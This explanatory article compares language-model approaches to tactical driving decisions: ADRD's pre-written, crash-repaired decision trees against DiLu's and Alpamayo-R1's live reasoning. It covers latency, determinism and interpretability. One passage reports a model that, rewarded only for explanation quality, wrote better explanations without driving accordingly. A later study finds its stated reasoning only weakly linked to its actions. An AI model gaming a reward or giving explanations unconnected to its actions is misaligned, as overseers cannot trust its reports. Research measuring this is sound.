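# Driving rules written in advance by language models, and what is lost without live reasoning

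## What it means to write driving rules in advance with a language model

An automated driving system controls a vehicle without a human driver. It must decide which manoeuvres to make, such as whether to stay behind a slow lorry or overtake it. Engineers have traditionally written rules for these choices by hand or trained a neural network to make them. More recently, researchers have turned to large language models, which are neural networks trained on huge collections of text. These models can answer questions, reason through problems in words and write computer code.

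A language model can reason about each traffic scene while the car drives, as in DiLu, which calls the model for every decision. It can also write a decision program before the car sets off and take no further part. In *ADRD*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025) take the second approach. Their system, also called ADRD, has a language model write driving rules as Python code and repair them after crashes in a simulator. The system in *Multi-Agent Orchestration with the Common-Sense Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs for Autonomous Driving* (2026) also uses a language model only offline, partly to extract static rules.

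### The tactical layer and the simulator

Engineers usually divide driving into layers. *Automated Driving*, a summary by the engineering standards body SAE, separates strategic matters (destinations and waypoints) from tactical ones (when to change lanes, turn or signal) and operational ones (steering, braking, accelerating). *Safe and Efficient CAV Lane Changing using Decentralised Safety Shields* (2025) uses a finer division. A route planner finds a way through the road network, and a behavioural layer decides whether to change lanes or stay in the current one. A motion planner turns that decision into targets for the vehicle's movement, and a controller carries them out. ADRD's rules operate in the behavioural layer, which corresponds to SAE's tactical layer.

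European Union law uses the term more broadly. In the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), the "tactical function" includes perceiving the surroundings, deciding on a manoeuvre and executing it. A program like ADRD only makes the decision, so separate components must supply it with positions and speeds and turn the wheel.

Zeng and colleagues tested ADRD in highway-env, a simple open-source traffic simulator. According to Farama Foundation's *Highway*, the simulated road has four lanes and 50 other vehicles by default, and the car earns reward for high speed and loses it for collisions. The standard observation is a table rather than camera images. EnvPool describes it as having one row per vehicle and five columns: whether the vehicle is present, its position along two axes, and its velocity along each.

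The car chooses from five meta-actions, or manoeuvre commands, listed in Farama Foundation's *Actions*: IDLE (keep going), FASTER, SLOWER, LANE_LEFT and LANE_RIGHT. Each one sets a target lane or speed, and built-in controllers steer and accelerate to reach it. If a command is unavailable, such as a left lane change from the leftmost lane, the simulator treats it as IDLE. In ADRD's tests the car received one command per second and had five speed levels, from 20 to 40 metres per second. SLOWER has no effect at the lowest level, which is 72 km/h, so no rule can stop the car in that setting. Zeng and colleagues told the model in its prompt that it could not brake.

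Many driving rules depend on time to collision, the gap to another vehicle divided by the closing speed. For a car following another, *Assessing the Criticality of Longitudinal Driving Scenarios using Time Series Data* (2023) gives the formula

$$TTC = \frac{x_L - x_F - l_V}{v_F - v_L}$$

where $x$ is position, $v$ is speed, $l_V$ is the vehicle's length, and the subscripts mark the leading and following vehicles. A car travelling at 30 metres per second, 25 metres behind one travelling at 25, has a time to collision of five seconds. The formula assumes that both speeds stay constant, and it applies only when the follower is faster. Where the predicted paths never meet, *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021) sets the value to infinity. Two cars five metres apart at the same high speed therefore look perfectly safe by this measure, until the one in front brakes.

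highway-env allows closed-loop tests, in which the system's actions change what happens next. A late lane change leaves the car in a worse position a second later, and the system has to deal with the result. In an open-loop test, by contrast, the system answers questions about recorded scenes, and a bad answer has no consequences for the next one.

### Two arrangements, stated formally

A policy is any rule that assigns an action to each state the vehicle can be in. If $S$ is the set of states and $A$ the set of actions, a policy is a function from $S$ to $A$. A decision tree is one kind of policy. Each internal node tests a variable, each branch follows from the result, and each endpoint names an action. The short program below, with invented thresholds, is a decision tree in the form that ADRD's model has to produce:

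```python
def on_step(observation):
    if observation.time_to_collision < 3:   # seconds
        if observation.left_gap > 30:       # metres
            return "LANE_LEFT"
        return "SLOWER"
    if observation.speed < 30:              # metres per second
        return "FASTER"
    return "IDLE"
```

With in-the-loop reasoning, the language model $M$ is itself part of the policy. At each time step $t$ it receives the current scene $s_t$, along with standing instructions and perhaps some memories of earlier drives (together, $q_t$), and its output determines the action:

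$$a_t = M(q_t, s_t)$$

With pre-compilation, the model instead maps a task description $d$ to a program. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning*, describe this process for games and simulated control tasks outside road traffic. A coding agent writes a first program $c^{(0)}$, studies feedback $f^{(k)}$ from trying it out, and revises:

$$c^{(k+1)} = M(d, c^{(k)}, f^{(k)})$$

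The version that performs best during development becomes the final program $c^*$. From then on,

$$a_t = c^*(s_t)$$

and $M$ no longer appears. ADRD follows the same pattern, with collision reports as the feedback.

Writing rules in advance differs from in-the-loop reasoning in when the model runs, not in the form of its output. In the general framework of *LLM4AD* (Cui, Ma and colleagues, 2024), the model also produces executable code as its policy, but its inputs include a description of the current driving context and a passenger's instructions. Writing new code in response to the present situation is still in-the-loop reasoning.

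### What becomes fixed

Once the program is finished, several things can no longer change unless someone issues a new version:

- The input variables. The example above reads three numbers. A mattress on the road or a police officer waving traffic aside corresponds to none of them, so the program behaves as though neither were there.
- The available actions. A program that can choose among five meta-actions cannot sound the horn or pull onto the hard shoulder.
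- The branch conditions and their order. If the speed test came first in the example, a car doing 25 metres per second would accelerate towards a vehicle it was two seconds from hitting.
- The numerical thresholds. Three seconds may be ample on a dry road and too short on ice, but the example has no variable for ice and no second threshold to switch to.

The car's behaviour still varies with traffic, but the program always gives the same response to the same input. It also returns an answer for every input, because its last line covers any scene that no earlier test caught, including scenes its author never imagined. The output doesn't show whether "keep going" was chosen for that kind of scene or returned by default. This is the main objection to offline methods in *REINS* (Cui, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which describes them as freezing the planner against situations that the offline material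 did not anticipate.

### The limits of the compiler analogy

The word "compile" comes from software engineering, where a compiler translates a human-readable program into instructions a processor can run. The translation must behave as the source program does. Computer scientists can sometimes prove that it does, either for a compiler as a whole or for a single translation.

Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues (2026) apply the term to business software in *Compiled AI*. In their design, a language model writes the code for a workflow once, and the code passes through four stages of checks before running without the model directing its flow. Their definition is somewhat looser than strict pre-compilation, because the finished code may still call a model for narrow subtasks such as reading a clinical note. They present the design as trading flexibility at runtime for predictability and a decision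 record that auditors can trace to a line of code.

The compiler analogy holds for timing, since the heavy computation happens once and the resulting program, which needs little, runs many times. It fails for meaning, because a compiler starts from a source program with an exact definition, whereas ADRD's model starts from a request to drive safely and efficiently, some traffic rules and a description of the road. These do not determine what a car should do 25 metres behind a braking van, so the model fills such gaps as it writes. ADRD never compares the program's choice in a scene with the choice the same model would have made by looking at that scene directly. *The New Compiler Stack* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) concludes that a model's output needs separate validation even when the model translates existing code and there is an exact source to compare against.

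A model may decide differently each time it faces the same situation, so there may be no single decision for a program to preserve. *Auto* (2026), which describes a system that replaces model calls with code only when the two match, reports how often models give the same output when a step is repeated. Across 560 recorded steps of agents' work, 87.1% showed no variation. The figure was 100% for classification and routing but only 17.5% for free-text summaries. Choosing among five meta-actions looks more like classification, so a model's driving choices might well be stable enough to compare with a program's. Zeng and colleagues did not report such a comparison; they measured how long each system drove safely and how quickly it responded.

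A mismatch between program and model is not necessarily a loss, either. A program that a model has repaired after several simulated crashes may avoid mistakes that the model would make when reasoning live. Tests have to establish whether it does, because the word "compile" does not imply better driving.

### Why engineers wanted it

The most obvious reason to write driving rules in advance is delay. Cui, Ma and colleagues wrote that language models typically need seconds to process text. A car on a motorway at 30 metres per second covers 90 metres in three seconds. REINS's developers compare the models' delay with the 50 milliseconds available to a planner that updates 20 times a second. In *DrivingBench*, Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler (2026) let general-purpose models drive a Toyota Corolla around a car park at no more than 3.5 metres per second, and the car kept moving while the model planned.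 In one development run, it rolled 2.4 metres during planning, and the control software then rejected a valid turn because the car's steering no longer matched the start of the chosen path closely enough.

However, delay is a weaker argument than it was when ADRD appeared. *FlashDrive* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) cut the response time of Alpamayo 1.5, a model built to reason about driving, from 717 to 151 milliseconds on a single graphics processor. *GridDriver* (2026) reports a planning step of 32.7 milliseconds, although that system produces its planned path before it finishes writing its explanation, which takes 153 milliseconds on average. Both would fit well within the one second that ADRD's tests allowed per decision. The time a pre-compiled policy saves in practice therefore depends on which model it replaces and how often the tactical layer has to decide.

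A second reason is that language models can give different answers to the same question. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) notes that this happens even under settings meant to prevent it. For commercial models accessed over the internet, *Belief-State Engine* (2026) traces the variation to causes such as batching requests and silent updates by the provider. Trooskens and colleagues cite earlier work in which accuracy differed by up to 15% between runs. *Are LLMs The Way Forward?* (2025) identifies this as a problem for vehicles, which need safe and repeatable actions. Developers can remove some of the variation by running a frozen copy of a model on their own hardware. Pre-compilation goes further, because ordinary code of the kind shown above returns the same action for the same input. Variation then occurs when the code is written, since two runs of the same procedure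 may produce different programs, and engineers have to choose one.

People can write fast, repeatable rules themselves, so the case for using a language model to write them rests on cost. Zeng and colleagues point out that traditional rule-based systems depend heavily on experts, are expensive to develop and adapt poorly to complex traffic. Each new situation requires more work by hand. A model that can draft rules from a description, and revise them from a crash report, could automate much of that work.

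### Interpretable, tested and verifiable

Transparency and reliability are separate properties of written rules, though advocates often claim both together. A policy is interpretable if a person can follow it from the inputs to the action by reading the policy itself. It is tested if someone has run it in a sample of situations and recorded the results. It is verifiable if someone can prove a stated property for every state in a defined set, under a stated model of the environment.

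The short program above is interpretable, but a reader could easily miss that it never checks whether a left lane exists. If the car is already in the leftmost lane and the gap reads as empty, the program returns LANE_LEFT, highway-env treats the command as IDLE, and the car carries on towards the vehicle in front. A few simulated drives would probably expose this flaw. A neural network, by contrast, can complete thousands of simulated drives without anyone being able to read its reasoning from its parameters. A decision tree with many thousands of branches may be too large for a person to understand, but a computer can still prove properties of it by checking the branches one by one.

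Proofs also differ in how much they establish. Anyone can confirm from the code that the example program never returns FASTER when the time to collision is below three seconds. Proving that the car never hits the vehicle ahead is much harder, because the result depends on how both vehicles move after each command. One method is reachability analysis, which computes every state the system could enter from a set of starting states. In ADRD's test setting, this proof would fail for the example program, because a car already at 20 metres per second, with a slower vehicle ahead and no room on the left, receives the command SLOWER and does not slow down. Zeng and colleagues offered no proof of safety for ADRD, but their decision trees are readable and were tested in 20 randomised scenarios at each level of difficulty.

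## Models that reason while the car drives: DiLu and Alpamayo-R1

A model that reasons during the drive can in principle use inputs that nobody listed in advance. DiLu and Alpamayo-R1 both work this way but have little else in common. DiLu, from 2023, sends a written description of the traffic over the internet to a general-purpose language model, which returns a manoeuvre. Alpamayo-R1, which NVIDIA introduced in 2025, takes in camera images, writes a short explanation and produces the path the car should follow.

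### One decision in DiLu

*DiLu* (Wen, Fu and colleagues, 2023) argues that people drive by applying general knowledge. Someone behind a lorry with a loose load keeps well back, even if they have never seen a load fall. A system trained only on driving data needs many similar examples to learn the same response. Wen and colleagues hoped that a language model could supply this general knowledge. They tested the idea in highway-env, with the same five meta-actions and one decision per second later used to test ADRD.

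In one of DiLu's worked cases, the car is travelling at 16.02 metres per second. Before the model makes a decision, a simple program converts the simulator's figures for position, speed and acceleration into sentences. The sentences describe one vehicle 29.55 metres ahead in the same lane, going slightly faster, and another 12.87 metres ahead in the lane to the right, going 5.88 metres per second faster.

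DiLu then searches its memory for similar situations. Each memory pairs a description of an earlier scene with reasoning that suited it. An embedding model turns the new description into a vector, a list of numbers, so that similar texts get similar vectors. The system retrieves the memories with the closest vectors (one, three or five in the tests). These memories can disagree. For one scene in the paper, two of the three closest memories recorded a decision to keep speed, and the third recorded a decision to slow down.

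The retrieved memories go into a prompt, along with fixed instructions, the scene description and the available actions. GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model that does the driving, then reasons in writing, one option at a time. In this case it rejected accelerating because the car ahead was going at nearly the same speed. It judged that it could safely keep its current speed or change lanes to the right, and it chose the lane change. A decoder extracted that action's number from the end of the response and passed it to the simulator.

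The reasoning reads sensibly, but GPT-3.5 wrongly treated 29.55 metres as more than its preferred following distance of 30 metres. Wen and colleagues correctly call the gap slightly short in their summary of the case. The reasoning also leaves out whether anything was coming up behind in the right-hand lane, which most drivers would want to know before moving over.

In another case, the researchers changed one sentence of the prompt to tell the model that the car needed to reach the rightmost lane and leave the motorway. GPT-3.5 concluded that the car could stay where it was, but moved it right because of the instruction. DiLu accepted this request in ordinary words, whereas a pre-compiled program can follow it only if its author provided an input for the desired lane.

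### How DiLu learns from a crash

DiLu's memory begins with a few examples that people wrote. After each drive, a reflection module adds to it. If the car finished without a collision, the module saves several of the decisions. If the car crashed, a more capable model, GPT-4, receives the scene and the reasoning behind the bad decision. GPT-4 must then explain the error, correct the reasoning and suggest how to avoid the same mistake.

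In the paper's example, GPT-3.5 had moved to the right, into a vehicle only 0.34 metres further along the road, after describing that distance as appropriate. GPT-4 identified the mistake and calculated a time to collision of 0.22 seconds by dividing 0.34 metres by the closing speed of 1.52 metres per second. It concluded that the car should have slowed down instead. That conclusion is right, but the calculation is wrong because the formula for time to collision subtracts the length of a vehicle, and two cars whose positions differ by 0.34 metres are side by side, with no gap between them.

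DiLu stores the corrected reasoning as a new memory and leaves both models unchanged, so the correction affects a later decision only if the search retrieves it and GPT-3.5 follows it. By contrast, when ADRD's model repairs its code after a crash, the new rule applies whenever its conditions are met. One advantage of DiLu's approach is that its memory could keep growing after deployment without anyone issuing a new program.

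### DiLu's original results

Wen and colleagues counted a drive as successful if the car made 30 decisions without a collision. Most tests took place on a four-lane road with fairly dense traffic. Without memories, GPT-3.5 never succeeded, and the median drive lasted fewer than five steps. With 40 stored memories and five in each prompt, it completed almost every drive. The researchers ran each setting only ten times, but the difference is large.

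Adding successful or corrected decisions to memory helped. With 20 memories, the median was 10 steps. Adding 12 successful decisions raised it to 24.5, and adding six corrected ones instead raised it to 21.5. Adding both kinds gave a median of 24.5, with slightly better results among the worst drives.

In a separate comparison, DiLu succeeded in 70% of drives, compared with 69% for GRAD, a system trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). DiLu used 40 memories, while GRAD needed 600,000 training episodes according to the paper's main text, or 600,000 individual actions according to its appendix. These figures exclude the vast amount of text OpenAI had already used to train GPT-3.5.

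The researchers then tested both systems on a five-lane road with denser traffic, without further training. DiLu's success rate halved to 35%. GRAD's performance fell by 85%, which would leave it succeeding in roughly one drive in ten. Another transfer test gave DiLu 20 memories from the four-lane road. On the busier road, the median drive shortened from 30 steps to 23 with five memories in each prompt, and from 13 to 5 with three. A set of 20 memories from CitySim, a collection of real vehicle movements, held up better on the busier road than a set from the highway-env simulator.

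These figures are dated, since much stronger models have replaced both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but they still matter because ADRD's developers later compared their system with DiLu. Wen and colleagues reported that each decision took five to ten seconds, including the response time of OpenAI's service. The simulator needed a decision for every simulated second, so its clock must have stopped while the model worked. A car travelling at 25 metres per second on a real motorway would have covered 125 to 250 metres before the answer arrived.

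### From camera images to a path

Alpamayo-R1 (Cao, Che and colleagues, 2025) handles much more of the driving task than DiLu. DiLu receives exact positions from a simulator, whereas Alpamayo-R1 has to find other road users in camera images. In most experiments, its inputs were images from two forward-facing cameras and a record of the car's recent movement. It outputs a path for the next 6.4 seconds as 64 points, each a tenth of a second apart.

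Alpamayo-R1 is built around Cosmos-Reason, a vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images). An encoder divides each picture into patches and converts them into tokens, the units the model uses to process both images and text. The model takes in these tokens along with the car's movement history and any navigation instruction, then writes a sentence or two about what the car should do and why. At one junction, for example, it wrote that the car was stopping for a stop sign and had to yield to a black SUV and a white pickup truck.

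A second network, the trajectory decoder, produces the movement. It is diffusion-based, which means that it starts with random numbers and refines them in steps into a usable plan. The plan specifies how hard to accelerate or brake and how sharply to turn at each point. To train the decoder, the developers take the controls from a recorded drive, $a$, and mix them with random noise, $\epsilon$:

$$a_t = t\,a + (1-t)\,\epsilon$$

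At $t=0$ the mixture is pure noise, and at $t=1$ it is the recorded drive. The network $v$ learns to predict $a-\epsilon$, the direction from the noise to the recording. On the road there is no recording, so the decoder begins with noise and repeatedly takes a small step in the predicted direction:

$$a_{t+\delta} = a_t + \delta\, v(a_t, o, r)$$

Here $o$ stands for the camera images and movement history, and $r$ for the written reasoning. The default is ten steps. Simple equations of motion then convert the controls into positions on the road.

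### Teaching the model to give reasons

Recordings of driving show what a driver did but not why. Cao and colleagues found that the explanations in existing datasets were often vague or mentioned irrelevant details, such as sunny weather. Some referred to events that had not happened yet. The developers therefore built Chain of Causation, a dataset of 700,000 video segments with structured explanations.

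Each explanation names a driving decision from a fixed list, with seven options for speed and eight for steering, and mentions only the features of the scene that led to it. Human annotators first watch the two seconds before the decision and mark possible causes. They then watch the next six seconds, in which the car acts, and write the explanation. This order stops them from citing later events as causes, such as a pedestrian stepping out after the decision. People checked or wrote roughly a tenth of the explanations, and models such as OpenAI's GPT-5 generated the rest.

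All of these explanations are reconstructions, because the annotators and GPT-5 did not make the driving decisions and inferred the reasons from video. A model trained on these explanations learns to write what a well-informed observer would accept as a good reason for a manoeuvre, which may not be what produced it.

After this training, the model still sometimes wrote one thing and planned another. At one stop sign it wrote that the car should stop and then pull away, but the planned path stopped halfway and never resumed. The developers used a final stage of reinforcement learning to correct such problems. The model produces several answers for the same scene, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. The reward combines three scores:

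- A large reasoning model grades the explanation from 0 to 5 against the one in the dataset.
- A rule-based check gives 1 if the path matches the explanation and 0 if it does not.
- A trajectory score favours paths close to the human driver's and penalises collisions and jerky movement.

In tests on a version with half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), rewarding only the quality of the explanation raised its average grade from 3.1 to 4.5, but agreement between explanation and path fell from 0.62 to 0.53, and the path moved slightly further from the human driver's. The model had learned to write better explanations without driving accordingly. Adding the consistency reward raised agreement to 0.85 and cut the average distance from the human's path to 1.92 metres, from 2.12 before reinforcement learning. With a safety reward as well, the rate of close encounters with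 other road users fell from 6.9% originally to 3.7%.

### Tests in difficult scenes

Reasoning should help most in situations that training data seldom covers. To test this, Cao and colleagues compared three half-billion-parameter models on a set of difficult recorded scenes. Each model produced six possible paths, and the score was the average distance between the human driver's path and the closest of the six. A model that produced only paths was off by 0.994 metres over six seconds. One that wrote explanations first was off by 0.868 metres, which the developers report as a 12% improvement. On more ordinary scenes, the improvement was 4.8%.

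The third model output meta-actions, such as braking or steering left, without reasons. Its error was 0.928 metres, so meta-actions alone accounted for just over half of the gain. Scoring the best of six paths is also lenient, because a car can follow only one.

The closed-loop test used AlpaSim, a simulator that rebuilds recorded drives as three-dimensional scenes. The developers picked 75 scenarios of 20 seconds each for their dense interactions between road users. The car left the road in 11% of them with reasoning, compared with 17% for the path-only model. Close encounters fell from 4% to 3%, a difference of less than one scenario and well within the margins of error. The average distance between such events rose from 0.38 to 0.50 kilometres. But when the developers left out close encounters that were not the car's fault, the two models were practically equal, at 0.87 and 0.86 kilometres.

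The clearest closed-loop benefit is therefore that the car left the road less often. The other road users in these tests followed their recorded movements, so they could not react to the car. The scenes were also chosen for being difficult, so they may include common situations such as crowded junctions.

NVIDIA also put the model in a test car, which drove through city streets without human intervention. NVIDIA reported no mileage, so the drives show that the system can run in a real car but not how often it would fail.

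Later results leave some doubt about how much large reasoning models add. In August 2026 NVIDIA reported AlpaSim scores of 1.50 for Alpamayo 2 Super, which has 34 billion parameters, and 1.37 for the ten-billion-parameter Alpamayo 1.5, with overlapping margins of error. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) presents a camera-only driving policy that outscored both Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 in the same simulator with 68 million parameters, less than a hundredth as many as Alpamayo 1.5. This shows that a much smaller model can match or beat them on this kind of test, but it doesn't prove that reasoning is useless, because the systems also differ in training data and method.

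### Where the time goes

Cao and colleagues measured a delay of 99 milliseconds between receiving the images and producing a path on an RTX 6000 Pro Blackwell, a powerful workstation graphics card. Encoding the images took 3.4 milliseconds, processing the full input took 16.5, and running the trajectory decoder took 8.8, with five refinement steps instead of ten. Writing a 40-token explanation took the other 70 milliseconds. Without the explanation, the whole process took 29 milliseconds.

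The public version of the model was far slower on different hardware. In *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation*, Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran it on a DGX Spark, a compact NVIDIA computer with 128 gigabytes of memory. Producing one path took about four seconds. The explanations were shorter, at 11 to 20 tokens, but the machine generated only about ten tokens per second, so the text took one to two seconds. The trajectory decoder took 0.65 seconds with ten steps, and preparing the inputs took 0.25 seconds. That leaves one to two seconds for encoding 16 images and processing the full input.

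Generating six possible paths raised the total time to 13.33 seconds because the public code repeats the reasoning for each path. Jeon and colleagues cut this to 4.10 seconds by sharing one piece of reasoning among all six paths and removing wasted work from the decoder.

The two studies do not contradict each other. The system in the 99-millisecond test generated about 570 tokens per second, more than 50 times the DGX Spark's rate. Cao and colleagues did not state the size of the model they timed, and the number of images may also have differed. A latency figure for "Alpamayo" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the hardware and settings used.

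### Is language-model reasoning too slow for driving?

Smaller models that run on board can respond faster than systems like DiLu, which rely on a large model on a remote server. Those remote systems are partly why live reasoning is commonly considered too slow, since a car can't wait several seconds for each answer. The car may also lose its connection. FlashDrive's developers had already cut Alpamayo 1.5's delay to a fraction of a second when NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) introduced Alpamayo 2 Edge in November 2026. This model, designed for the company's in-car computer, DRIVE AGX Thor, has about two billion parameters and writes an explanation only when the situation requires one.

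| System | Where it ran | Written reasoning | Time per decision or path |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiLu (Wen and colleagues) | Remote OpenAI service | Step by step, every decision | 5–10 seconds |
| Alpamayo 1 (Jeon and colleagues) | DGX Spark | 11–20 tokens | About 4 seconds |
| Alpamayo-R1 (Cao and colleagues) | RTX 6000 Pro Blackwell | 40 tokens | 99 milliseconds |
| Alpamayo 2 Edge (NVIDIA) | DRIVE AGX Thor | Only when needed | 160–190 milliseconds |

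At 30 metres per second, a car travels less than six metres in 190 milliseconds. That delay is short enough for tactical decisions made once a second, but too long for a planner that updates 20 times a second. It is therefore no longer true in general that language models reason too slowly to drive.

Developers have to shrink a model to run it on board, and NVIDIA describes preserving the quality of the model's reasoning and driving as a key challenge. One approach is to use a large model such as Alpamayo 2 Super as a teacher for smaller ones, so that the large model never has to run in the car.

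The longest delays can also be much longer than typical ones. The code that Jeon and colleagues tested allows explanations of up to 256 tokens. They never saw one longer than 20, but a maximum-length explanation would have taken about 25 seconds at the speed of their machine. Developers can set a lower limit, but this could cut off useful reasoning. A decision tree doesn't have this problem, because no decision requires more tests than there are on its longest branch.

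### Does the written reasoning explain the driving?

Written reasoning does not make a driving policy interpretable in the strict sense, although developers often present it as a way to make automated driving transparent. The reader sees only an explanation that the policy produced. That explanation could still be a reliable guide to the policy, but this has to be tested.

DiLu writes out its reasoning first and takes its action from the end of that text. Even so, GPT-3.5 wrote that 29.55 was more than 30 and still reached a plausible decision. A reader can't easily tell which written steps the decision depended on.

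The Alpamayo-R1 paper reports a 37% gain in consistency between reasoning and action during reinforcement learning, from 0.62 to 0.85. To calculate the score, a program classifies the car's path (braking while going straight, for instance), infers the intended action from the explanation, and checks whether the two match in both speed and steering. After training, they still failed to match in about 15% of cases. Some improvement was to be expected, because the developers had rewarded the model for passing this kind of check.

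An explanation and an action can match without one causing the other. Suppose the cameras show a red light. The image could make the decoder brake and, separately, make the language model write that the car is stopping for a red light. The consistency score would be perfect even if the text had no effect on the braking. Alpamayo-R1's design allows this because the decoder receives information from the images as well as the text. To find out whether the text affects the driving, researchers have to change the text while keeping the images the same.

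Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, did this with four driving models, including Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo 1.5. They replaced a model's explanation with one that had a different meaning, and measured how far the path moved. An instruction to stop for a pedestrian, for example, became a statement that the way ahead was clear. Any change of wording might shift the path a little, so they also tried a paraphrase with the same meaning and subtracted its effect:

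$$\Delta = D(a_{\text{changed}}, a_{\text{original}}) - D(a_{\text{paraphrase}}, a_{\text{original}})$$

where $D$ is the distance between two paths. If the model acted on its stated reasons, $\Delta$ should be large. They found that it was small compared with the effect of blanking out the cameras, and the pattern held across the different models and test sets. They also edited objects out of the camera images when a model had named them as reasons, to see whether its explanation and path would change. Overall, they concluded that the written reasoning was only weakly connected to the driving.

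The Alpamayo-R1 model in this study had not gone through reinforcement learning, so the result does not directly test the version with the 37% gain. Alpamayo 1.5 had, however, and the general finding still applied to it. Blanking the cameras is also such a drastic change that almost any edit to the text would seem to have a small effect by comparison. A weak connection between the text and the driving is not always bad for safety. If the text wrongly describes the road as clear while the cameras show a pedestrian, the car should ignore the text, although the text then does not explain what the car did.

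The latency study offers indirect support. When Jeon and colleagues gave six paths one shared explanation instead of six separate ones, the paths remained about as varied and accurate. In simulation, the car drove 137 metres before its first failure, compared with 132 metres with separate explanations. But the six explanations often overlapped, so this was not a strong test of what the text contributes.

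*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models understand what affects the car. It distinguishes, for example, between a green light that lets the car proceed, a pedestrian who would matter only if they stepped out, and a parked car that makes no difference. The best of 13 models answered 70.6% of the questions correctly, and four did worse than random guessing. Models that answered well were no more likely to plan accurate paths. When the question described a changed scene, most models either overreacted or kept to their original path.

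Written reasoning can still help engineers find faults. Before reinforcement learning, Alpamayo-R1's reasoning at one construction site described ordinary driving behind a red car and did not mention the barriers. An engineer who read that would know where to start looking, but would need further tests to tell whether the model had missed the barriers or only left them out of its reasoning. A safety check that examines the chosen action directly does not depend on the explanation being true.

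## How ADRD writes and repairs a driving decision tree

ADRD also has a language model reason in writing about traffic, but the model does so before the drive and produces a readable program. Zeng and colleagues leave most of the work of improving that program to the model, through a loop of writing, simulated driving and repair.

ADRD has an Information Module that describes the driving task in words, an Agents Module that writes the rules, and a Testing Module that runs them in highway-env. In the Agents Module, the language model takes on three roles, each with its own prompt. The Planner writes driving tactics in ordinary language, the Coder turns them into Python, and the Summarizer works out what went wrong after a crash. The model was o3-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI released in early 2025.

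### From a road description to tactics

The Information Module takes data such as the number and width of the lanes and the car's position and speed, and turns them into text. It adds a list of driving rules drawn from traffic regulations.

The researchers prompt the Planner for tactics that are safe and efficient in the scene described and also work in other scenes, and they instruct it to follow the driving rules strictly. Besides warning it that the car cannot brake, they advise it to consider moving to a lane with a wider gap when slowing down will not prevent a collision. Some of the knowledge in the finished rules therefore comes from the researchers, who knew where a program was likely to fail.

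Each tactic has a name, a condition for using it, a priority and a list of steps. The one that Zeng and colleagues set out in full is called "Active Lane Change Operation", and it works like this:

1. Check the distance to the vehicle ahead and how fast the gap is closing. The tactic applies when the distance is well below the safe distance and the gap is closing rapidly.
2. Look for enough space in the next lane. If the car is not in the leftmost lane, give priority to the left; otherwise, consider the right.
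3. Check that the move is safe, given the speeds of other vehicles and any other hazards.
4. If it is, change lanes immediately.
5. If it isn't, slow down, following a separate tactic called "Conservative Deceleration".

A driving instructor could read this and object to parts of it, but a computer couldn't run it because it contains no numbers. In ADRD, the Coder chooses the numbers that define a safe distance or a rapid approach.

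### From tactics to code

The Coder's prompt contains the tactics, a description of each available variable and the five meta-actions. The model must write a complete Python function named `on_step`, which takes the current observation and returns one meta-action.

The function below illustrates how the lane-change tactic might look as code. Its variable names and thresholds are invented, and it adds a simple third tactic for speeding up on a clear road.

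```python
# Illustrative only: not ADRD's own code
def on_step(obs):
    # Tactic 1: Active Lane Change Operation
    if obs.gap_ahead < 40 and obs.closing_speed > 4:   # m, m/s
        if obs.lane > 0:                               # lane 0 is leftmost
            if obs.left_gap_ahead > 25 and obs.left_gap_behind > 15:
                return "LANE_LEFT"
        elif obs.right_gap_ahead > 25 and obs.right_gap_behind > 15:
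            return "LANE_RIGHT"
        return "SLOWER"            # Tactic 2: Conservative Deceleration

    # Tactic 3: Use a clear road
    if obs.gap_ahead > 80 and obs.speed < 30:
        return "FASTER"
    return "IDLE"
```

Suppose the car is in the second lane from the left, travelling at 30 metres per second, 35 metres behind a vehicle doing 25. The gap is under 40 metres and is closing at 5 metres per second, so the lane-change tactic applies. The car is not in the leftmost lane, so the function checks the lane to the left, where the nearest vehicles are 60 metres ahead and 40 metres behind. Both gaps are large enough, so the function returns LANE_LEFT.

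If the vehicle behind in the left lane is only 10 metres away and everything else stays the same, the test for the left lane fails. The `elif` branch runs only when the car is in the leftmost lane, so Python skips it and the function returns SLOWER. The simulator then lowers the car's target speed to 25 metres per second, the speed of the vehicle in front, so the gap soon stops shrinking.

### A crash and its repair

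The same branch can also cause a crash. Suppose the car is already at its minimum speed of 20 metres per second, 36 metres behind a van travelling at 14. A lorry is keeping level with the car on the left, and the right-hand lane is empty. The function returns SLOWER, which has no effect at the lowest speed level. Each second, the function repeats the command and the gap shrinks by six metres, so the car hits the van after six seconds.

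The Testing Module then writes a collision report with the recent paths of the car and the vehicles around it. The Summarizer receives this report, the tactics and the code, and has to decide whether the tactic was bad or the Coder implemented it badly. Its prompt lists typical faults of each kind. A tactic may be too aggressive, leave out an important condition or contain ambiguous rules, while code may contain an incorrect safety check or fail to handle an unusual case.

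Here the fault could lie in either place, because step 2 of the tactic has two readings. If "otherwise" means "if the car is in the leftmost lane", the code follows the tactic exactly, and the tactic has overlooked an obvious way out. If it means "if the left lane won't do", the tactic is fine and the Coder misread it. The Summarizer would send its advice to the Planner in the first case and to the Coder in the second. Both routes could lead to the same new code for the lane-change branch:

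```python
        if obs.lane > 0 and obs.left_gap_ahead > 25 and obs.left_gap_behind > 15:
            return "LANE_LEFT"
        if (obs.lane < obs.last_lane
                and obs.right_gap_ahead > 25 and obs.right_gap_behind > 15):
            return "LANE_RIGHT"
        return "SLOWER"
```

The car now moves right when it encounters the van. The old code checked the right-hand lane only when the car was in the leftmost lane, which always has a lane to its right. The new code can do so from any lane, so the repair needed one extra test to make sure the car isn't already in the rightmost lane.

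The repair also changes what the car does in scenes it already handled well. In the earlier example with a vehicle close behind on the left, the car slowed down and followed safely. Now it will pass on the right if that lane is free, which many European countries restrict on motorways. Further simulated drives might show whether the new branch causes new crashes, but Zeng and colleagues do not describe rerunning earlier scenes after a repair to check that the car still handles them well.

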